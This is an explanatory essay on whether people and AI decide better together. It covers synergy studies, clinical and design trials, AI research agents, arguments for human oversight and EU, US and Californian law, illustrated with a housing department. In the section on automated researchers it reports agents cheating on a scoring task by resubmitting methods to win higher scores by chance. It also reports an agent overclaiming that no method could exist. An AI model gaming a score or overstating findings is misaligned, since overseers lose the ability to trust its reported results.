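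In a deliberative poll, people give their views before and after receiving information and discussing an issue. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. AI agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed, even though they were built from the survey answers of 498 real people connected with the poll.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict opinions. The agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The housing department could use this to prepare with little effort. An officer could ask simulated tenants to criticize the draft the day before it goes out, and one of them might well ask whether the fans work. She could then add that question to the feedback form for the tenant in flat 14 to answer.

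## Whether people and AI do better together

Suppose the housing department's surveyors label 80% of complaints correctly when they work alone and 86% when they can see the AI's labels, while the AI alone labels 88% correctly. The surveyors do better with the AI's help, but the department is paying for their work and getting slightly less accurate labels than the AI produces by itself. Managers who compare only the first two figures might well miss this and conclude that the combination works.

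Researchers call it human augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and human–AI synergy when the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. The surveyors' 6-point gain is augmentation but not synergy, because the surveyors with AI are still 2 points below the AI alone. Of the two, only synergy shows that adding a person makes the labels more accurate than full automation would, though a department may have other reasons to want a person to decide.

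*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines complementarity as the conditions under which teams "outperform either humans alone or AI systems alone". This means the team does better than both, though a reader could easily take "either" to mean only one of them.

### Three accuracy figures

Testing for synergy takes three figures: the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In two of them, the results were very different:

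| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change from people alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The difference comes from what people do when they and the AI disagree. If they keep every answer on which both agree, then

accuracy together = share both get right + (share only one gets right × how often people pick the right one)

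Suppose that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On the hotel reviews, both would then be right in 40% of cases and only one in 48%. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have been right in 69% of those cases. On the birds, only one would be right in 36% of cases, and people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of these, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

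Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, since people who are right 55% of the time on a question with two possible answers do barely better than chance and have little basis for overruling the AI.

### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three figures. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, which used different measures, including accuracy, error and quality.

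To put such results on one scale, the review uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / S × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, S is the pooled standard deviation and N is the number of participants. The last factor corrects for a bias in small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

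The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, included 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and reached the same two conclusions:

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Together, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
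| Together, compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

AI usually helps people, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary widely, and in the 2024 review much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

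The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), but this result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. Sorting complaints is a decision task and drafting a problem statement is a creation task, so the review gives somewhat more reason to expect synergy in drafting than in sorting.

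There are reasons not to read too much into the negative average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. Comparing the pair with the higher-scoring partner also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage when the partners are about equally good. If both are truly right 75% of the time and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of their two scores will average about 76%. A pair that is also right 75% of the time would then appear to do a point worse. This can hardly explain the much larger losses where the AI was clearly stronger.

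*AutoAnalysis* has a different weakness. AI agents did nearly all the work, including searching for papers, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from another company check 30 more. The AI's check found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain errors. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so over 90% of them can't be used to measure synergy.

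As AI improves, more tasks will probably fall into the group where the AI is stronger and people's involvement has tended to lower accuracy.

### What might produce synergy

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive but far from significant (g = 0.22). *AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031), but this evidence is weak because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. With a dozen unrelated tests, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

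The idea makes sense, though, and the department's costing of reviews shows how it can work. In that example, the AI alone left 1,200 errors and surveyors who judged every complaint left 500, but having surveyors judge only the less certain labels left 320. This is synergy, and it didn't require anyone to argue with the AI about individual complaints.

People may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers showed any participants the right answer after each item.

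| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | g = −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | g = 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | g = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | g = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn from feedback whether to believe it. This might be why explanations made no overall difference in the 2024 review. But the bottom right cell contains only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

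The housing department could provide feedback cheaply by sending each surveyor the repair crew's findings. A surveyor who learns that 9 of the last 20 windows labelled "windows kept shut" were jammed will read the next such complaint more carefully. But the feedback would arrive weeks late, and only for flats that somebody visited. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

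The department can also test for synergy itself by comparing the AI's labels with the reviewed labels on the same complaints, using blind expert labels as the answer key. Suppose review corrects 6% of all labels and spoils 3%, which raises accuracy from 88% to 91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the department would need about 780 complaints:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 780

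At six minutes each, that takes one expert 78 hours, or two experts 156 hours in total. This is a lot of work, but little compared with years of review that may be making the labels worse.

### The older case for mechanical judgement

Psychologists were debating whether experts predict better than formulas long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting such things as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would pass a course. In nearly every study, the rules did at least as well as the experts.

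Nearly a hundred such comparisons existed by 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person's answer can vary with fatigue or the last case they saw. Experts also seldom learn how their predictions turned out. In some of the studies, experts were shown the formula's answer. Their predictions improved but were generally still worse than the formula's, which is augmentation without synergy.

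Meehl gave the best-known exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. An officer who knows that a contractor signs off visits he didn't make has a similar reason to overrule the AI. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted the point in principle but argued that experts think they have found such exceptions too often. If an officer overrules the AI on 100 complaints and has a good reason in 20 of them, the other 80 changes can easily do more harm than the 20 do good.

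In these studies, researchers had already chosen what to predict and which facts the formula would use. The outcome, such as a parole violation, usually became known later. The studies are therefore strong evidence on how to combine known facts into a prediction, but much weaker evidence on who should decide what to predict, which is the kind of choice involved in writing a problem statement.

### Doctors who score below the AI they consult

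The most famous recent example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Half of the fifty physicians worked through written cases with GPT-4, and the other half used only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

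Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, anchored on their own first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier account of Everett and colleagues' trial, starts from this result. The doctors in Everett's trial came much closer to the AI's score when working alone than those in Goh's trial did.

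| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | How the trial set and scored the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 92% | 76% | Written cases, which experts scored with a rubric |
| Everett and colleagues (2026) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% | Written cases with structured questions |
| Chanda and colleagues (2026) | 71% | 88% | 83% | Multiple-choice questions from existing test sets |

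The AI alone scored highest in all three trials, so none of them found synergy. The two newer trials did find clear augmentation, so the AI's failure to help doctors in the 2024 trial probably wasn't due to a permanent limitation of doctors or of AI.

In each trial, someone had examined the patient, chosen which symptoms to record and written them up in a clear order before the AI started. The AI never had to notice, for example, that a patient was avoiding a question about alcohol. Its score when working alone therefore measures how well it reasons from a good description of the problem, and fully automating a consultation would require more than that.

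People also decided which answers were correct. For a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, experts wrote five cases and agreed on the scoring through a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgements over several rounds. This is a sensible way to define good care, but participants can only earn marks for what they write down. A busy doctor who reaches the right diagnosis in two lines may score lower than an AI that spells out every alternative, so some of the AI's lead could reflect how thoroughly it writes up its answers.

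Evidence from cases with medical images is less clear. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models that read both images and text. Physicians were more accurate with such a model than without one, but the studies conflicted on how well the models diagnose alone. The 2024 review's pattern suggests that synergy is more likely on any of these tasks where the models are weaker than physicians.

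### Designers who reframed problems with GPT-4o

Little of this evidence concerns writing problem statements. The closest experiment is in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025). Reframing means changing what you take the problem to be. In their standard example, office workers complain that the lifts are slow, but faster lifts would be unsafe. If the real problem is that waiting is frustrating, the building's owner can improve the waiting area instead.

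The experiment used three everyday problems, such as an office that has grown too large to agree on where to have lunch. Each designer submitted two new frames in a fixed format and chose the better one for analysis. In that format, a frame for the housing dispute might be: if we approach mould as a problem of missed repairs, the solution could be a repair crew. The analysis covered 280 designers in four groups:

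- 62 worked without AI.
- 72 received finished frames from GPT-4o and could build on them.
- 88 went through a nine-step method with GPT-4o, which also proposed stakeholders, their perspectives and underlying themes.
- 58 talked to GPT-4o in any way they liked.

Fifteen designers with a strong understanding of reframing then rated the frames without knowing which group they came from. Their ratings for novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, and the designers with AI reported about as much effort as those without. Of the 218 designers who used AI, 93 said they had difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel.

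The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because Shin and colleagues designed it to detect medium-sized effects. Each expert rated 36 frames, which gave only about two ratings per frame. GPT-4o is also an old model. A current one might well propose better frames, but finding out would require repeating the experiment.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that AI widened the gap between skilled and unskilled designers. Among designers who used AI, those who did well in a quiz on reframing produced frames that were about 13% more novel than the others'. Without AI, the gap was not statistically significant. The difference in sample sizes weakens this evidence. The group without AI included only 18 high scorers, compared with 61 among the AI users, so a gap of the same size could be significant in the larger group and not in the smaller one. The result is still a useful warning for a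 department that hopes AI will make up for a lack of training.

The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4o worked alone, so it tests only augmentation and doesn't show whether the designers improved on GPT-4o's frames or made them worse. The researchers also wrote the problems, and the raters were other designers. Nobody asked office workers whether a frame captured what bothered them about lunch, and nobody tried out the solutions. If housing experts rated frames for the mould problem in this way, "missed repairs" might score well for usefulness even if nobody had missed a repair.

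### Two tests of AI researchers

Research involves both defining a problem and solving it, so it is a good place to look for where people still add something. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams that checked whether findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams did worse when AI led than when it assisted, but AI-assisted teams did no better than teams working without AI.

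Two other studies from 2026 tested how far AI agents, which work through many steps with little supervision, can do research on their own. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The unpublished papers' authors, who had formulated the questions, graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

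They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, and the authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. In the project on personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, found that none worked and argued, without enough evidence, that no such method could exist.

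The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team were known sceptics about rapid AI self-improvement. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, and they plan to test newer models.

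In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a much more closely defined job. An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against what people intend, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The researchers chose ten such failures and three to five tests to measure each one. The agents proposed training methods, applied them to a small model and received a score after every attempt.

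For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. With shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the ordinary mean is 0.5. This rewards methods that improve the score on every test over those that do very well on one.

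The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test they had never seen. They didn't eliminate the failures. In several runs on agreeing with users' mistakes, for example, they closed less than a third of the gap.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

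Another experiment comes closer to testing synergy. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. People had already fixed the goal and the tests for both sets. The two sets did about equally well, so human advice on where to begin had no measurable benefit.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
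| Who defined the problem | The authors of two unpublished papers | The researchers, who chose ten well-studied failures |
| Who decided what counts as success | The same authors, who judged the finished papers | The researchers, who chose the tests in advance |
| Feedback during the work | Written reviews that the agent had to interpret | A score after every attempt |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten failures |

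People defined the problem in both studies. The main difference was that Chen and colleagues' agents could always see whether an attempt had worked, while the other agents had to judge whether their evidence answered the question. Other differences may have mattered too, such as the originality a leading conference expects.

A score doesn't remove the need for checking either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. They also limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. That limit matters because, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), results from research that is hard to supervise can look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

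In the housing department, improving the classifications is more like Chen and colleagues' task. With a few hundred settled labels, an agent could test prompts overnight and keep those whose classifications best match the surveyors', and the surveyors' own suggestions for the prompt might add little. Finding out why the flats are mouldy is more like the task the agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' study, because the agent has no score to check whether it has identified the wrong cause.

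## The case for decision support and the objections to it

If an AI system labels complaints more accurately by itself than a surveyor does with its help, accuracy is a reason to automate. The case for having a person decide then needs other grounds as well. It has five main arguments, some of them much stronger for a problem statement than for a single label.

### Facts the system doesn't have

1. Some facts that matter never reach the AI, because nobody wrote them down or attached the file.
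2. An expert often knows them.
3. Her knowledge helps only if she can change the result.

Therefore an expert should decide, with the AI's output as one source of information.

But an officer's prejudices and mood also affect her decisions. She may believe that tenants on one estate exaggerate, or be stricter on a Friday afternoon than on a Monday morning. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%, when executives had expected about 10%. An AI can be biased too, especially if it learned from officers' past decisions. However, the department can test it for bias by running the same complaint through it a hundred times with only the tenant's name changed, which wouldn't be practical with an officer.

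An officer whose judgements are inconsistent can still know useful facts, so it makes sense to separate those facts from her overall judgement. Suppose she knows that one contractor signs off visits he never made. If she overrules the AI only when she happens to read an affected complaint, she might correct ten complaints. If she reports the fact and a colleague confirms it by phoning twenty tenants, the department can relabel all 300 complaints that depend on this contractor's entries. The third premise is therefore too strong, because the department can also use her knowledge by adding it to the system. When a fact matters only once, like the broken leg in Paul Meehl's example, someone still needs to be able to overrule the AI on the spot.

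### The authority to choose

1. The facts alone don't settle a problem statement. Someone has to choose whose harm counts and where the problem's boundary lies.
2. Each choice helps some people at the expense of others.
3. Only someone with authority over the matter may make such a choice for other people.
4. An AI system has no such authority.

Therefore a person who has it should decide what the problem statement says.

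Suppose the housing department has £200,000. It could treat surface mould in 400 flats at £500 each, or repair leaks in 50 flats at £4,000 each. A draft problem statement about "mould in many flats" would favour the first plan, while one about "a few blocks that let in water" would favour the second. Inspectors can count the flats, but the elected council and the managers who answer to it should choose between many small improvements and a few large ones.

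A critic can accept all four premises and still favour automation, because people can use their authority in advance. The council could decide once that children's bedrooms come first, and the AI could apply this rule to every complaint. It might well follow the rule more faithfully than an officer who is also unelected and privately thinks that pensioners deserve priority.

This objection is largely right about classification. Once the council has approved a codebook, an officer who checks labels is applying the council's choices rather than making new ones. But no codebook covers every case. A rule about children's bedrooms doesn't cover a grandmother with lung disease, and an AI that gives her high or low priority makes a choice that nobody authorised. The department should have a person decide such cases and add the decisions to the codebook.

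Someone also has to write the first rule, and the department writes much of it when it settles the problem statement. A manager who signs the AI's draft without seeing an alternative has barely made a choice, so she should see at least two competing statements before signing.

### Someone to answer for the decision

1. If a wrong decision harms a tenant, someone owes her an explanation and a remedy.
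2. An AI system can't pay compensation or lose its job.
3. It is unfair to hold a person responsible for something she couldn't control.

Therefore a person should answer for the decision and have real control over it.

Organisations can easily keep the first half of this conclusion and drop the second. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an action can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

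The housing department could do the same to an officer who has to approve 300 remedies in a seven-hour day, which gives her 84 seconds for each. If she approves a leaflet for a tenant whose window is jammed, and the tenant's son ends up in hospital with asthma, the file will show her name and the time of her approval, but not who decided that she should approve 300 a day.

Elish's objection is a reason to assign responsibility according to what each party controls. The supplier should answer for faults it knew about and didn't disclose, and the manager should answer for the codebook and the length of the queue. The officer should answer only for cases where she had the time and evidence to judge.

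Also, the argument shows only that someone must answer for the system, which doesn't by itself require a person to decide every case. A city is liable for a faulty lift even though no official approves each journey, and it could be liable for an automated leaflet in the same way.

### A chance to object

1. Every method gets some cases wrong, and the person affected often knows why.
2. She can correct the mistake only if she learns of the decision and its grounds, and can reach someone with the power to change it.
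3. That someone must be able to consider facts that the original rule ignored.

Therefore a person must be available to reconsider the decision.

This supports allowing appeals after the decision at least as well as it supports review beforehand, and reviewing every case in advance is slow and costly. All tenants, including the 88% whose label was already right, wait while the surveyors spend 1,000 hours reading. With full automation, tenants could have an answer the same day, and the surveyors could spend their time on the people who object.

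How well that works depends on how many people object. If the AI mislabels 1,200 complaints and one in five of those tenants appeals, the department corrects 240 mistakes and leaves 960. The more confident tenants will probably be the ones who appeal. Many others won't realise there is anything to appeal against, because a leaflet about opening windows doesn't look like a decision to refuse a repair.

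The department could make objecting much easier by sending each tenant a text message: "We have recorded your problem as 'windows kept shut'. Reply NO if this is wrong." If 70% of the mislabelled tenants replied, surveyors would correct up to 840 of the 1,200 mistakes. That may be good enough when the worst result is a wasted month. If the decision is to evict someone, or to leave a child in a mouldy room for the winter, an appeal may come too late, so a person should review the case first.

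### One mistake, 1,200 times

1. An AI system tends to treat similar cases alike, so one fault can affect all of them.
2. The faulty decisions may take effect before anyone notices.
3. Some of their effects are hard or impossible to undo.

Therefore a person should check decisions before they take effect.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how bad this can be. In the second half of the 2010s, the government used automated income averaging to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only in the other six months, when he earned nothing. His average would be A$500 a fortnight all year, so he would seem to have hidden income while on benefits. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$720 million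 on some 470,000 debts, but people had already gone through years of fear and hardship.

Robodebt wasn't a language model, and people designed its rule. A department of clerks can also follow a bad rule for years. An automated fault can be faster to fix, since one change to the codebook can correct every label in an hour, while retraining twenty officers may take months. An officer who reads complaints one at a time may also miss a pattern that a simple count would reveal.

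These objections weaken the case for reviewing each item, but uniform mistakes are still especially dangerous because they are harder to notice. If twenty officers handle 60 complaints each and one of them misunderstands jammed windows, some of her tenants will have neighbours who got a carpenter for the same problem. They may notice the difference and complain. If the AI makes the mistake, every tenant with a jammed window gets the leaflet, so comparing with neighbours won't reveal it.

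A practical compromise is to have a person approve the remedies in batches. The department could apply the AI's remedies to 100 complaints, then visit some of the flats before continuing. A fault that affects 5% of complaints would reach about 5 tenants before the first check, compared with 60 if all 1,200 remedies went out at once.

Robodebt also shows why appeals have to lead to changes in the rule. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against income averaging in individual cases. The government accepted those rulings for the people concerned but kept using the method on everyone else.

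### Oversight as a seal of approval

A further objection applies to all five arguments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight expected of them. Requiring it can then make things worse, because it lends legitimacy to flawed systems and lets suppliers and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause.

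The council might refuse to buy the housing department's AI system if it hears that the system mislabels 12% of complaints. If the managers add that a surveyor checks every label, the council will probably agree to buy it, even though nobody has measured how many errors the surveyors catch. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar criticism that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

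Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval.

This is a good answer to the problem of the unread queue. The department can test its surveyors with planted errors and give the council the results. But a full public review of every minor tool would take a lot of time, and councillors may not know how to judge the evidence. Agencies also rarely have to justify their existing manual procedures this way, so the requirement could keep a bad manual process in use when an automated one would be better. It would be fairer to ask for the same evidence about both, and to save the full procedure for systems that can seriously harm people.

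### Where the law draws the line

Four legal texts draw the line in quite different places:

| Text | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Did a significant decision rest solely on automated processing? | In force, with reform of the GDPR under negotiation |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Can people understand, override and stop a high-risk system? | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
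| US guidance on clinical decision support | Can a clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation? | Current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding |
| California's SB 947 | Did a person corroborate an AI-based firing or disciplinary decision? | Signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand human intervention.

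An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The Court of Justice of the European Union made a related tactic much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant about whom SCHUFA had supplied negative information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points to the finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

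Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court was worried about a gap in legal protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the scoring behind it would escape Article 22. A housing department that runs its own AI both labels the complaint and chooses the remedy, so it is uncertain how directly the judgment would apply. But guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 reject token human involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A department would therefore have a weak defence if its reviewing officer simply clicked through 300 approvals a day.

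The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider GDPR reform on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current wording applies.

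The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

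This requires a person to decide before the output takes effect only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. For other high-risk systems, a trained supervisor who can step in might be enough, so those systems could be almost fully automated.

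Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored worse when they received wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the housing example, the provider can print a warning in the manual, but the department decides how many complaints an officer has to review.

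The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to reduce the burden of the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept Article 14's wording but delayed the date from which providers and deployers must comply. For stand-alone systems, the delay is 16 months from the original date, which National Law Review gives as 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the package's most consequential change. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's business federation, lists a later final deadline, 2 August 2030, for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

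**The FDA's test.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws its line between software that it regulates as a medical device and software that it doesn't. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or the trace from a heart monitor.
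2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language who should use the software, what information it needs, how they built it, and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also see relevant gaps in each patient's data, such as a missing test result. The FDA advises putting the most important information first, because too much detail can make a review harder.

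Urgent decisions fail this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

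This is the most useful of the four tests for designing a review, because it covers what the reviewer can see and whether she has time to read it. But the test depends on what developers intend the software to make possible, so a doctor who never opens the explanation doesn't turn the software into a device. Software that fails the test can still be legal if it meets the rules for devices.

California's new law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also covers employers who rely "primarily" on such a system, a term it doesn't define. They must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description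 of the data about them that the system used. In legal proceedings, once there is proof that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it complied with the law or didn't rely primarily on the system.

The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the AI's output with the same data that produced it, instead of using personnel files or witness interviews. For example, a faulty scanner might record a warehouse worker as idle for two hours a day, leading the AI to recommend firing him. A manager who checks the scanner data will find the two idle hours and could claim to have corroborated the recommendation, although she has only reread the faulty data.

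Concern about the burden on businesses shaped this law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The 2026 version leaves out hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It also requires notice only after the employer has used the system. These are reasonable ways to limit the burden, since losing a job usually does more harm than missing one assignment, but they leave rejected applicants without this protection.

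### What makes decision support real

An officer who can formally overrule the AI may still be unable to do so in practice. The housing department can check five conditions:

| Condition | What the officer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About six minutes per complaint | She approves one every 84 seconds |
| Access to the source material | The full complaint, photographs, the repair log and the tenant's phone number | She sees only the AI's summary |
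| Competence | Knowledge of damp in these blocks and of the labels the AI often confuses | She can't explain why a label is wrong |
| Authority to refuse | Power to reject a label, order a visit or report a missing category | She needs permission to disagree but not to agree |
| A record of changes | The AI's label, her own label, her reason and her evidence | The file contains only the final label |

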